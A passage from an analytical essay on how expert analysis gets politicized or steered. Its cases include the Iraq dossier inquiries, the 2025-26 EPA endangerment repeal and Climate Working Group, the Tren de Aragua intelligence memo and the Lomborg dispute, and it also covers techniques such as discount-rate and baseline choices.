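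Chilcot also found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, which is hard to reconcile with the emails unless "improperly" is read narrowly. Hutton had offered one possible explanation, that Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues to write more firmly than they would have in an ordinary assessment.

Blair said in 2016 that Chilcot's report should put an end to allegations of "bad faith, lies or deceit". He has a fair case on lies, since the inquiries found that people in both governments largely believed what they said about the weapons. But sincere belief doesn't answer the charge of overstatement, or explain how they responded to later evidence. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. If the assessment had been guiding the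 decision, somebody should have wanted to know whether it was still right. Butler was surprised that neither the policymakers nor the agencies re-examined the intelligence as these results came in. Chilcot found that nobody in the British system had ever identified and examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

The American agencies later gave the White House unwelcome news, but it had little effect. Pielke (2025), in *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*, quotes Robert Hutchings, who from 2003 to 2005 chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the Estimates. In 2004 the council warned that the insurgency in Iraq was growing and that the American occupation, not foreign fighters, was causing it. According to Hutchings, "no one on the policy side" wanted to consider this. This is one chairman's recollection, but it suggests that an administration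 may not use sound analysis even when it gets it.

### The Climate Working Group, 2025–26

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. As Adler pointed out, the Clean Air Act requires the agency to regulate once it makes such a finding, so the finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. EPA announced in January 2025 that it would reconsider the finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). In March the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, described a package of rollbacks, including the reconsideration, as "a dagger straight into the heart of the climate change religion". It would have been very odd for him to keep the finding after that.

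That spring Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to review climate science. All five were known for doubting that climate change is as dangerous as most climate scientists think. Officially they were to "provide clarity and balance". According to *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026), emails that came out later show that officials had given the group the narrower task of providing EPA with a scientific record for the repeal.

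The five met in private. The Energy Department published their report on July 29, 2025, the same day that EPA proposed to repeal the finding. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief*, EPA used the report in its proposal to argue that many assumptions behind the 2009 finding were "unduly pessimistic", that the agency had failed to count the benefits of a warmer climate, and that predictions of warming were very uncertain.

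Some Energy Department staff had read the report before publication and sent mostly hostile comments. The authors' replies had little substance and led only to trivial edits, according to RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain* (2026). RealClimate is a blog by climate scientists who strongly oppose the group, so the word "trivial" should be read with some caution, but anyone can check the emails. In one of them, Koonin advised the others to keep their emails among themselves, because the public could request those sent to department addresses and people "of nefarious intent" might twist them. McKitrick jokingly drafted the verdict he expected from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the government on science: "unfortunately biased and incomplete". RealClimate also reports that Energy Department appointees briefed Pielke on the group's work on June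 24, before the group's existence was public, and that the blog's writers could not find anything he had published about it at the time.

The National Academies did object, though in different words. They concluded in a 135-page report that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009.

Meanwhile two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balance and openness from outside groups that advise the government. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* describes the case. The government argued that the law did not apply because the five had only exchanged facts with an official. Judge William Young rejected this in September 2025, finding that the five had given advice on climate policy. He refused to order the immediate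 release of their records, but that December he gave the government two weeks to produce them. Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026) reported that the Environmental Defense Fund then used the records to ask EPA to withdraw its proposal.

On January 30, 2026, Young entered judgment that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee" and not exempt from the law, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). Critics of the report tend to leave out the ruling's limits. Young dismissed EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law. He was satisfied that the released records had made up for the earlier secrecy. The case was about how Wright had set up the group, so the plaintiffs' win didn't mean that the report's science was wrong.

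Two weeks later, on February 12, EPA repealed the finding anyway. According to Guillén and Chemnick, the agency set the group and its report aside in a footnote to the final rule, citing "concerns raised by some commenters". The National Academies' review was also irrelevant, since the repeal was now "a matter of statutory interpretation". Zeldin still had "concerns" about the 2009 science, but EPA did not use them to justify the repeal. The Harvard programme thinks EPA probably decided that relying on the report had become a legal risk.

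#### Would the repeal have happened without the report?

EPA came unusually close to carrying out the counterfactual test. It had one report that called the danger exaggerated, then a second, from a much more authoritative body, that called the danger greater than before. It repealed the finding without relying on either. The repeal therefore did not depend on the first report, and it went ahead despite the second.

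EPA's defenders can reply, correctly, that the agency's main argument was legal from the start. In its July 2025 proposal, quoted in DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to rescind GHG Endangerment Finding*, EPA first argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, and attacked the science only "in the alternative". The law firm Beveridge & Diamond also identified the legal argument as the primary one in *EPA Proposes to Rescind Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. That argument is much older than the working group. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA's general counsel made a similar one in 2003, before the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. Lawyers routinely offer fallback arguments, and dropping one isn't usually considered bad faith.

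This argument supports the repeal but does little to defend the report. If EPA has no power to regulate these gases whatever harm they do, the repeal didn't depend on what five scientists thought about that harm. Officials wanted the report as a second argument in case judges rejected the first, which is what Boswell calls substantiating use.

None of this means the five wrote things they didn't believe. Wright said in the report's foreword, "I exerted no control over their conclusions", and he had little need to, since he could read their earlier work before he chose them. The blogger Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, describes them as "five of the top people in the field", but even if they are, that doesn't answer the complaint that all five came from the same side of it.

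The final rule may depend on science more than EPA suggests. One of its grounds is that vehicle standards make no material difference to climate harms, because the standards for new vehicles would change global temperature by only a tiny fraction of a degree. That claim rests on a calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* accuses EPA of "cloaking" disputes about climate science as disputes about the statute. The Union is not neutral, since it was one of the plaintiffs against the working group. But its complaint is easy to test on this ground, because EPA could not have called the standards futile if the calculation had shown a large effect on temperature.

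EPA also changed the basis of that calculation. In a July 2026 court motion that Menton quotes, opponents of the repeal said that the proposal based its futility argument on the working group's draft, but that the final rule contained a new analysis with previously undisclosed data and methods. Commenters could not have checked an analysis they hadn't seen, though Menton calls the objection "beyond trivial". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, two groups of petitioners had asked EPA in April to reconsider the rule because it relied on technical work that the agency did after public comment closed.

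#### The $1.3 trillion

EPA's draft economic analysis included a 30-page appendix arguing that buyers prefer petrol cars so much that they might keep driving old ones rather than buy electric ones. The appendix made up nearly half of the 63-page study. According to review records that Guillén and Chemnick describe, the White House's regulatory office inserted it in the last days of the review. EPA left it out of the final version.

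When President Donald Trump announced the repeal, he said it would eliminate over $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs. The figure comes from the EPA's study, which covers the years to 2055 and estimates savings of almost $1.1 trillion from cheaper new vehicles and another $200 billion from buying fewer electric vehicles and chargers. But a table in the rule also includes almost $1.5 trillion in costs to the public, mainly for more fuel, repairs, maintenance and insurance, not counting any damage to health or the climate.

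In another EPA scenario, where fuel stays cheaper than the Energy Department's reference forecast, the repeal saves a net $250 billion. It saves almost $800 billion if the analyst counts only the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel, on the theory that buyers ignore the rest. The Congressional Research Service reports that the repeal came out ahead in three of the four scenarios. It adds that EPA's 2024 studies had found net benefits from the standards themselves, and that the 2026 study, unlike those, put no figure on the health effects of other pollutants. Readers can see most of these choices in the full table, but the president's announcement gave no indication of the costs.

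#### Where the lawsuits stand

The challenge to the repeal is before the federal appeals court in Washington. Seventeen health and environmental organizations filed the first petition in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, and Massachusetts and two dozen other states and territories filed another in March. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side. On October 5 the court refused to suspend the repeal during the case or to pause the case while EPA considered the requests for reconsideration. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a schedule for written arguments. By late November the court had not ruled on whether the repeal was lawful.

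The judges will also have to deal with a smaller dispute that bears on timing. Some petitioners say that EPA finalized its written response to public comments after announcing the rule, and they want the earlier version in the record. If the two versions differ much, readers can see which answers to its critics EPA wrote after making the decision.

EPA has tried to make the repeal hard to overturn. It declared that each of its three main legal conclusions is enough by itself, and that the futility of regulating would justify the repeal even if all three failed. Majone defended after-the-fact reasons because critics can refute them and change the outcome. In this case critics may have to refute all four reasons, although the judges don't have to accept EPA's view that each one is enough by itself.

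### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua, 2025

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, without the usual immigration hearings. The act applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Trump therefore needed to connect the gang to a government. In the proclamation he said the gang was acting at the direction, "clandestine or otherwise", of the regime of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

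American intelligence agencies had already looked at this in February, and most had concluded that Maduro's government did not control the gang. After the *New York Times* reported that finding, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked the National Intelligence Council to rethink it. In emails that the *Times* later published in part, Kent argued that sending gang members into the United States was the act of a hostile nation, even if Venezuela's government was not specifically directing them. In early April he asked for "some rewriting" and more analysis, "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

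The council wrote a new memo, dated April 7, and kept the main conclusion. It judged that Venezuela was a permissive place for the gang to operate, but that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly dissented because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. The U.S. government released the memo in May after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. About a week later, news outlets reported that Gabbard had dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

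Gabbard's office said that the two were holdovers from the Biden administration who had politicized intelligence, and that Gabbard was ending such abuses. Kent's defenders described his request as an ordinary call for more context. A senior official may ask analysts to reconsider, especially when one agency reads the evidence differently, and Kent's email would be unremarkable if it had said that the council overlooked the FBI's sources. But the reason he gave for the rewriting was that the document might be used against his superiors. As with Powell's email about the Iraq dossier, that reason would have applied even if the draft had been entirely correct.

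The dismissals of Collins and Langan-Riekhof look like punishment, because they came soon after an unwelcome memo became public and the administration has not published evidence that either of them slanted an assessment. Timing alone can't prove that, since a new director may replace senior staff for many reasons. But whatever Gabbard intended, the remaining analysts saw that the people in charge of the memo were dismissed.

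The counterfactual test is easier to apply here, because Trump signed the proclamation after most of the agencies that assessed the gang's ties had rejected the claim he was about to make, and his administration kept defending it after the second memo. Pielke thinks the administration "wanted reality to support" its legal case. He adds that if the council wouldn't help, officials could carry out deportations under another law or produce alternative intelligence. He defines politicized intelligence as intelligence in which political expediency affects judgments about reality. Officials tried to make the analysis fit the decision but apparently failed. The April memo's main judgment survived, so the memo was not politicized by Pielke's definition.

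The proclamation presented the link to Maduro as a fact and did not mention that most of the government's own analysts thought otherwise. A president is free to disagree with his intelligence agencies, and Phil Willis would have accepted such disagreement from a minister who admitted to it.

### The scientists against Lomborg, 2001–03

In these three cases, politicians wanted something from experts, but experts themselves started the campaign against Bjørn Lomborg's *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. No government had commissioned them, and there was no single decision for their analysis to fit. But many already supported strong environmental policies, including the Kyoto Protocol, which Lomborg considered a waste of money.

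*Scientific American* asked four scientists to assess Lomborg's book for its January 2002 issue. John Holdren, who later became President Barack Obama's science adviser, reviewed the chapter on energy, and the others covered climate, population and biodiversity. The Union of Concerned Scientists arranged its own reviews. This was legitimate work, because a book with thousands of footnotes and so much press attention needs specialists to check it. A reader who wanted to know whether Lomborg had the extinction figures right was better off asking a biologist.

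Critics made a different claim based on the errors they found. Holdren wrote that exposing the book's mistakes was "not a political act but a scientific duty", a sentence Jasanoff discusses in her American Scientist review. Pielke reads it as a sign of the linear model, and someone who believes in that model can take part in a political fight while sincerely denying that they are doing so. The charge is serious because it would make some of the book's most distinguished critics stealth advocates.

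In January 2003, the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty ruled that Lomborg's book was objectively dishonest, though they did not find that he had meant to mislead anyone. They had relied heavily on the critiques in *Scientific American*. That December, Denmark's science ministry overturned the ruling, partly because the committees had not properly documented the alleged errors. The ministry found that the committees had issued critics' conclusions as an official verdict without checking them enough themselves, but it did not declare the book accurate.

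Jasanoff thinks Pielke is unfair to Holdren. She sees great value in the "dispassionate, informed inquiry" of expert committees, even though their members inevitably bring values to it. Holdren had sat on many such committees and may have been defending their way of reaching a shared view against one man's idiosyncratic book. Jasanoff also disagrees that experts should always widen the choice. In Britain, a 1984 report helped to calm a bitter dispute over embryo research by drawing a line at 14 days, after which researchers may not experiment on an embryo. The experts narrowed the options, and she thinks both science and the public gained.

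Jasanoff is right that correcting an error isn't advocacy just because it helps one side. Whether Lomborg misread a study doesn't depend on what Holdren thought about Kyoto. Pielke's charge holds only if Holdren went from "this book is wrong" to "so the policy is settled", and Holdren's sentence alone doesn't show that he did. The threats to boycott Lomborg's publisher are better evidence of a political campaign, but Holdren didn't necessarily support them.

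Jasanoff is less convincing on Kyoto. Pielke complains that climate scientists embraced the treaty too eagerly when their findings could have supported many other policies. Jasanoff answers that there were good political reasons to support it, since a treaty keeps countries negotiating and may improve over time. That argument is respectable, but it is political, and Pielke does not object to scientists who make such arguments openly as issue advocates.

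Her defence of expert inquiry also depends on the forum passing "democratic tests of balance and fair representation". *Scientific American* printed four critics of Lomborg and no defenders in its January issue, and gave him space to reply only months later. A magazine doesn't have to be as balanced as a government committee, but it can't claim a committee's authority either. Wright's panel was a government committee, so it did need that balance, but he filled all seven seats from one side.

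## How can an analysis be steered without a false statement?

The analyst who left the 1 percent totals out of the council's table wrote nothing false. Before calculating anything, an analyst has to decide what the problem is, which options to compare, what would happen without the project, which effects to count, how to weigh the future against the present, which model to use and how to report uncertainty. A competent person could make most of these choices in more than one way. Someone who wants the levee can therefore make each choice in its favor and still defend every step.

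US agencies face the same choices when they write a regulatory impact analysis, the official study of a proposed rule's need, alternatives, benefits and costs. In *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Dudley, Belzer and colleagues (2017) give non-economists ten tips for reading these studies and warn that their writers may skew them towards one outcome "wittingly or unwittingly".

### The problem, the options and the baseline

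Accurate descriptions of the same problem can favor different options. If a town's problem is that the river overflows, the obvious answer is a levee. If the problem is that 200 families live where it floods, a buyout looks better, and if it is that people sleep through floods, the town needs a siren. Dudley and colleagues tell readers to be wary of anecdotes that illustrate a problem's symptoms without identifying its cause. Their own advice also has a starting point, since they usually ask first why markets won't solve the problem, and they presume against a new rule unless existing ones look inadequate. Someone who cares mainly about who bears a risk would start elsewhere.

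An analyst can also steer a decision by choosing which options to list. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, joked that the classic way to steer a policymaker was to offer nuclear war, present policy or surrender. The town's analyst could list the $18 million levee between a $60 million levee and a pile of sandbags, and the council would probably feel that it had made a moderate choice.

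An analyst can also hide a bad option inside a good one. The levee costs $18 million and prevents $25 million of damage over fifty years, ignoring interest. Suppose it has two stretches. The northern one costs $10 million and protects 180 of the 200 homes, so it prevents $22.5 million of damage. The southern one costs $8 million and prevents only $2.5 million. The benefits of the whole levee exceed its cost, but the town would be $5.5 million better off without the southern stretch. Dudley and colleagues therefore want separate figures for each part of a rule.

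The baseline is the analyst's account of what would happen without the project. If a third of the owners would raise their houses on piers anyway, the levee prevents only about $16.7 million of damage and no longer pays for itself. If builders are going to put another 100 houses on the low ground, it prevents $37.5 million. Nobody knows which will happen, and the levee may itself encourage the building. The analyst would then be crediting the levee with protecting houses that are only there because of it.

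### Which effects to count

The town's table lists the water that the levee pushes onto farms downstream but puts no dollar value on the damage. If that damage averages $150,000 a year, the levee's $7 million advantage over doing nothing disappears. An analyst could justify leaving the farms out by saying that the council answers only to the town. National governments do something similar. Dudley and colleagues say that American studies should generally count effects on US citizens and residents, and report effects on other people separately.

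Some studies count only a policy's costs or only its benefits. In 2016 Donald Trump told a rally in Ohio that excessive regulation cost the economy $2 trillion a year, and a House resolution that year put the cost of federal regulation at "$1.88 to $2.03 trillion". Parker (2019), in *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement*, traces the figures to two studies, one of them written for the National Association of Manufacturers. Parker, a law professor and a fierce opponent of the rollback, thinks both studies used bad methods. But Congress couldn't decide whether to repeal regulations from even a perfect estimate of their costs, because it would leave out their benefits.

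People who want a rule can also count its benefits generously. Some rules aimed at one pollutant also reduce others, and these side benefits, or "co-benefits", may be larger than the intended ones. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues for counting them all. Its example is the national 55 mph speed limit, which Congress passed in 1974 to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. It would be strange to ignore the lives saved because the law was meant to save fuel. Dudley and colleagues agree that all significant effects should count, but they would ask why this rule is the best way to get the side benefits. A rule aimed directly at the second pollutant might achieve them at lower cost.

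### The discount rate

The town's table ignored interest, and that favoured the levee. Economists usually discount, meaning they count a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today, so leaving interest out amounts to choosing a discount rate of zero. If the analyst discounts fifty years of flood damage at 3 percent a year, the levee's total comes to $20.6 million, doing nothing comes to $15.4 million and the warning system to $13.9 million. The levee goes from the cheapest of the three options to the most expensive. The warning system has a lower total than the levee at any rate above about 0.7 percent.

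Two respectable rates can also give opposite answers. Suppose engineers propose a much larger levee that would protect the town centre too. It costs $100 million now and avoids $400 million of damage, all of which, to keep the sum simple, would come thirty years from now. At a discount rate of *r*, that benefit is worth 400 / (1 + *r*)³⁰ million dollars today:

| Discount rate | Value today of the damage avoided | Gain or loss after paying for the levee |
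|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $221 million | $121 million gain |
| 3 percent | $165 million | $65 million gain |
| 7 percent | $52.5 million | $47.5 million loss |

The levee passes at any rate below about 4.7 percent and fails at any rate above it.

The usual argument for 3 percent is that it roughly matches how people trade spending now against spending later, judging by what savers have historically earned on safe government bonds after inflation. The argument for 7 percent is that the money could be invested elsewhere. Private investment has earned about that much before tax, and at that rate $100 million would grow to $761 million in thirty years, enough for the town to pay for the flood damage and have $361 million left. This argument is good if the levee displaces private investment, but weaker if residents pay for the levee by eating out less. It also assumes that somebody will invest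 the money and give it to the flood victims. If nobody does, the council has to decide how much the losses of people thirty years from now should count, which economics can't settle.

In *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the discount rate as a normative choice made by the analyst. In practice, the White House makes much of that choice. In 2003 it told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. In November 2023 the Biden administration lowered the rate to 2 percent, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, and in January 2025 Trump ordered a return to the older guidance. The big levee would have passed easily under the 2023 guidance. Under the older guidance,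 it passes at 3 percent and fails at 7, which at least shows the council that the answer depends on the rate.

### Models and the people who choose them

An analyst needs assumptions as well as data to predict what a new policy will do. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski gives an example from his work with Daniel Nagin on young offenders in Utah. Judges had sent some to residential institutions and let others stay at home, and Manski and Nagin wanted to know whether confining all of them would increase or reduce reoffending. The records implied that it would increase reoffending if the judges had been choosing whichever sentence would best prevent it, but reduce reoffending if they had been confining the riskiest offenders. Without any assumption about the judges, the records supported only weak conclusions. Manski and Nagin published all of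 these results, but an analyst who favored one policy could have published only the result that supported it.

A much larger experiment tested how far such choices can move a result. Nate Breznau and many colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. The teams had to decide, for example, whether to count all immigrants in a country or only recent arrivals, which countries and years to include, and which other differences between countries to adjust for. They ran about 1,250 statistical models. The effect was significant and negative in roughly a quarter of the models, significant and positive in 17 percent, and not significant in the rest. Overall, about six in ten teams rejected the hypothesis, a quarter supported it, and the others said that the data couldn't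 test it.

Nobody was paying these teams for a particular answer. Breznau and colleagues recorded more than a hundred of the teams' design decisions, but these left over 95 percent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. They also reported that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs hardly predicted the teams' results.

George Borjas and Breznau re-examined the researchers' beliefs in a paper first circulated in 2024 and reached a different conclusion. Before the experiment, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Among the 158 researchers in 71 teams whose answers were used, teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find a more negative effect. The difference came from how the teams designed their models. Participants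 had also scored each other's designs, and they gave lower marks to those of teams with strong views on either side.

These results don't show that anybody cheated, because the published estimate looks the same whether a researcher tried several models and stopped at one whose result they liked or honestly found certain methods more natural. Views weren't randomly assigned, so pro- and anti-immigration teams may have differed in other ways. Relatively few participants wanted tougher laws. Two papers that share an author and use nearly the same data also disagree about whether beliefs mattered, which is awkward but illustrates the problem being studied.

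Other critics think the 2022 study exaggerated the disagreement. Maya Mathur and colleagues replied that nearly all the estimated effects were very small, so the teams largely agreed that immigration made little difference. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the hypothesis was too vague, and that some teams were answering different questions. This is a good objection to using the study to measure how unreliable social science is. But decision-makers often ask vague questions, and one like "Is the levee worth it?" leaves an analyst at least as much freedom as the teams had.

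### Incredible certitude

Having picked a model, the analyst has to decide how confident to sound. Manski describes the difficulty with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but they also make the conclusions less believable. Analysts who want a definite answer tend to accept the strong assumptions and then report the answer as though it didn't depend on them. Manski calls the result "incredible certitude", and distinguishes six kinds:

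| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction that may not be true | Journalists report an official budget forecast as fact |
| Dueling certitudes | Analysts make exact predictions that contradict each other because they start from different assumptions | Two studies of cocaine policy recommend opposite things |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen in advance | Milton Friedman argued for school vouchers by putting the burden of proof on public schools |
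| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst assumes without good reason that a finding will hold elsewhere | Regulators use a drug trial of two or three years to predict effects over a lifetime |
| Illogical certitude | An analyst makes an error of logic | A researcher fails to disprove a hypothesis and treats it as proved |
| Media overreach | Reporting is premature or exaggerated | A newspaper presents one early result as settled |

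Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for President Obama's health care law. In March 2010 the CBO, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, predicted that the law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter gave no margin of error. For the following decade it offered only a "broad range", and it told one congressman that yearly projections that far ahead would not be meaningful because the uncertainties were too great. Manski points out that the uncertainties it listed, such as changes in how doctors practise, could have arisen soon after the law passed, not just after ten years.

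Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, removed what he considered budget gimmicks and predicted that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. He used different assumptions from the CBO's but didn't accuse it of arithmetic errors. His forecast and the CBO's were $700 billion apart and neither included a range, so each side in Congress had an exact number to quote.

Policymakers used two cocaine studies in a similar way in the 1990s. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1 percent would cost the government $34 million through treatment, or $783 million through controlling supply in the producing countries. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that disrupting supply at the source would cost only a few tens of millions. The White House's drug policy director cited RAND in favour of treatment, while a Republican committee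 chairman held a hearing on the other study to defend interdiction. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski later reviewed both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy.

Analysts have reasons to leave out their doubts. Manski repeats a possibly untrue story that an economist once gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Some of Manski's colleagues think that clients can't cope with anything but a single number. Manski doubts this because ordinary people make sensible probability judgements when researchers ask for them, and British departments already have to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. The flood town's council could cope with two sets of totals.

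### Cost estimates for 258 transport projects

If forecasters are honest but unsure and give single numbers, their errors should go in both directions. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, tested this on 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998, worth about $90 billion in total. After adjusting for inflation, they compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate available at the time of the decision to build.

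The final cost was higher than the estimate in 86 percent of cases, and 28 percent higher on average. Railways went over by 45 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent and roads by 20 percent. Estimates had not improved over the seventy years.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes can't explain this pattern. Bad data and unforeseeable problems should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and forecasters should improve with practice. Optimism might explain why the errors go one way, but they find it hard to believe that a whole profession stayed optimistic for seventy years without learning. Promoters always have a reason to keep estimates low, because cheap projects get approved. They conclude that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", though they don't call this final proof. Their evidence about motives comes mostly from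 Martin Wachs, who interviewed American transit planners. One admitted repeatedly lowering a project's costs and raising its passenger numbers to satisfy a local politician.

A promoter can often get the same effect without inventing a figure. When the company building the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the estimate was a best case, which assumed no delays, design changes, difficult geology or contract disputes. Each assumption might have held on its own, but it was very unlikely that all of them would. Investors thought the estimate was the expected cost.

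The argument against optimism as an explanation for inaccurate forecasts is weaker than it looks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people expect their own projects to go smoothly even when they know that similar ones went badly. A tunnel can also take so long to build that its forecasters have left before anyone knows the final cost. Flyvbjerg's later work treats optimism and misrepresentation as causes that act together.

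Cost overruns can also arise without optimism or lies, through the choice of which projects to build. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) pointed out that governments mostly build projects that look cheap, and that some look cheap only because somebody underestimated their cost. Suppose three towns each want a levee that will really cost $20 million, and their honest engineers estimate $16 million, $20 million and $24 million. If no council will pay more than $22 million, only the first two towns build, and their levees go over budget by an average of 12.5 percent. The third estimate, which was too high, never appears in the records of finished projects. Because the same selection happens with each new set of projects, it could also produce overruns for seventy years without anyone learning from them.

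Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that road estimates are better because American states get much of their road money by formula, which leaves less reason to understate costs. But selection should also be weaker where approval depends less on the estimate, so it fits this finding too. Researchers would need the estimates for rejected projects to separate the two explanations. Selection alone could produce underestimates in 86 percent of cases only if errors were large or councils were strict, and it can't explain what Wachs's planners said they had done. Some forecasters clearly lied, but nobody can tell from these 258 projects how much of the 28 percent was due to them.

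The sample included every project with usable data, so it wasn't random. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this makes their figures too low, because managers with embarrassing overruns are less likely to share their accounts.

### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 EPA used an argument much like Manski's to stop putting a dollar value on some of the benefits of cleaner air. It did so in the economic study for its final rule on new gas turbines, which are mostly used in power plants. That study gave no dollar figure for health benefits. The study for a stricter version, which the Biden administration proposed in 2024, had estimated them at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

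The change concerns ozone and fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across, which get deep into the lungs). EPA used to estimate how many early deaths a rule would prevent and multiply that number by the "value of a statistical life". Economists derive this value from what people pay to reduce small risks. If people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $1 million.

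EPA (2026) wrote that its old methods "often provided the public with a false sense of precision". It particularly criticized multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, since a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It also argued that the health effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner, especially below the national air quality standards. It objected, too, that fine particles and ozone had supplied most or all of the monetized benefits of many rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told the *New York Times* that business groups had complained about this for years. EPA said it would keep counting tons of emissions and return to dollar values once it trusted the models. Zeldin wrote that the agency would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution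 limits", as ABC News (2026) reported.

Resources for the Future, a research institute that has long favoured cost-benefit analysis, replied that EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods. It added that the national standards are policy decisions, and that studies continue to find deaths from fine particles at levels below them. EPA did not hold costs to the same standard as benefits. It discussed their uncertainty in one short paragraph and still reported them in dollars. *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, objects that readers can learn almost nothing about health from tons of emissions unless someone estimates who will breathe them.

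EPA had a point about false confidence. When it tightened the fine-particle standard in 2024, its press release cited "up to $46 billion" in net health benefits and "as much as $77" for every dollar spent. Those are the top ends of ranges, and the remedy is to print the bottom ends too. A figure left out counts as zero when someone adds up the dollars, and EPA doesn't believe that the value is zero, because the same study links fine particles to early death. Even Susan Dudley, lead author of the guide to impact analysis and a critic of inflated benefits, was dissatisfied. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) summarizes her view that the new rule "fails to reform" the agency's methods.

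The missing number probably mattered little for the turbine rule itself. The final rule differs so much from the 2024 proposal that the $670 million figure no longer applies. EPA's yearly figures total between about 770 fewer tons of nitrogen oxides by 2032 and 220 more, so the rule could improve health or worsen it.

A less noticed choice, counting costs and savings over different periods, had a larger effect on the rule's totals. EPA calculated that the rule would save $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate, or $6 million to $28 million at 7 percent. The savings come from letting some companies install more efficient turbines that burn less fuel, and EPA counted the fuel savings over each turbine's thirty-year life. But it counted the running costs of the extra pollution controls only until 2032. If those costs continued at their 2032 level for another 25 years, they would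 add about $43 million at the 3 percent rate, and the low end of the range would become a loss of about $9 million. Dudley and colleagues tell readers to check that costs and benefits cover the same period.

EPA disclosed both time periods, and some of its other choices made the rule look worse. It assumed more expensive pollution controls than many companies will need, and said so. It also compared the efficient turbines with cleaner ones than the old standard required, which made the extra pollution look larger. An agency trying to make the rule look good would be unlikely to have chosen that comparison. A reader who noticed only the fuel savings, or only the expensive controls, could have made a convincing case for bias in one direction or the other.

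The new policy on health benefits matters more for rules with large effects on air pollution. In May 2026 Zeldin told Congress that EPA was working on a better way to price these benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November that repealing the standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, in addition to any climate harm. EPA's own study of the vehicle repeal put no figure on those health effects, so critics can't challenge the assumptions behind one, as EPA's supporters can with the $780 billion estimate.

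## How often does analysis change what governments do?

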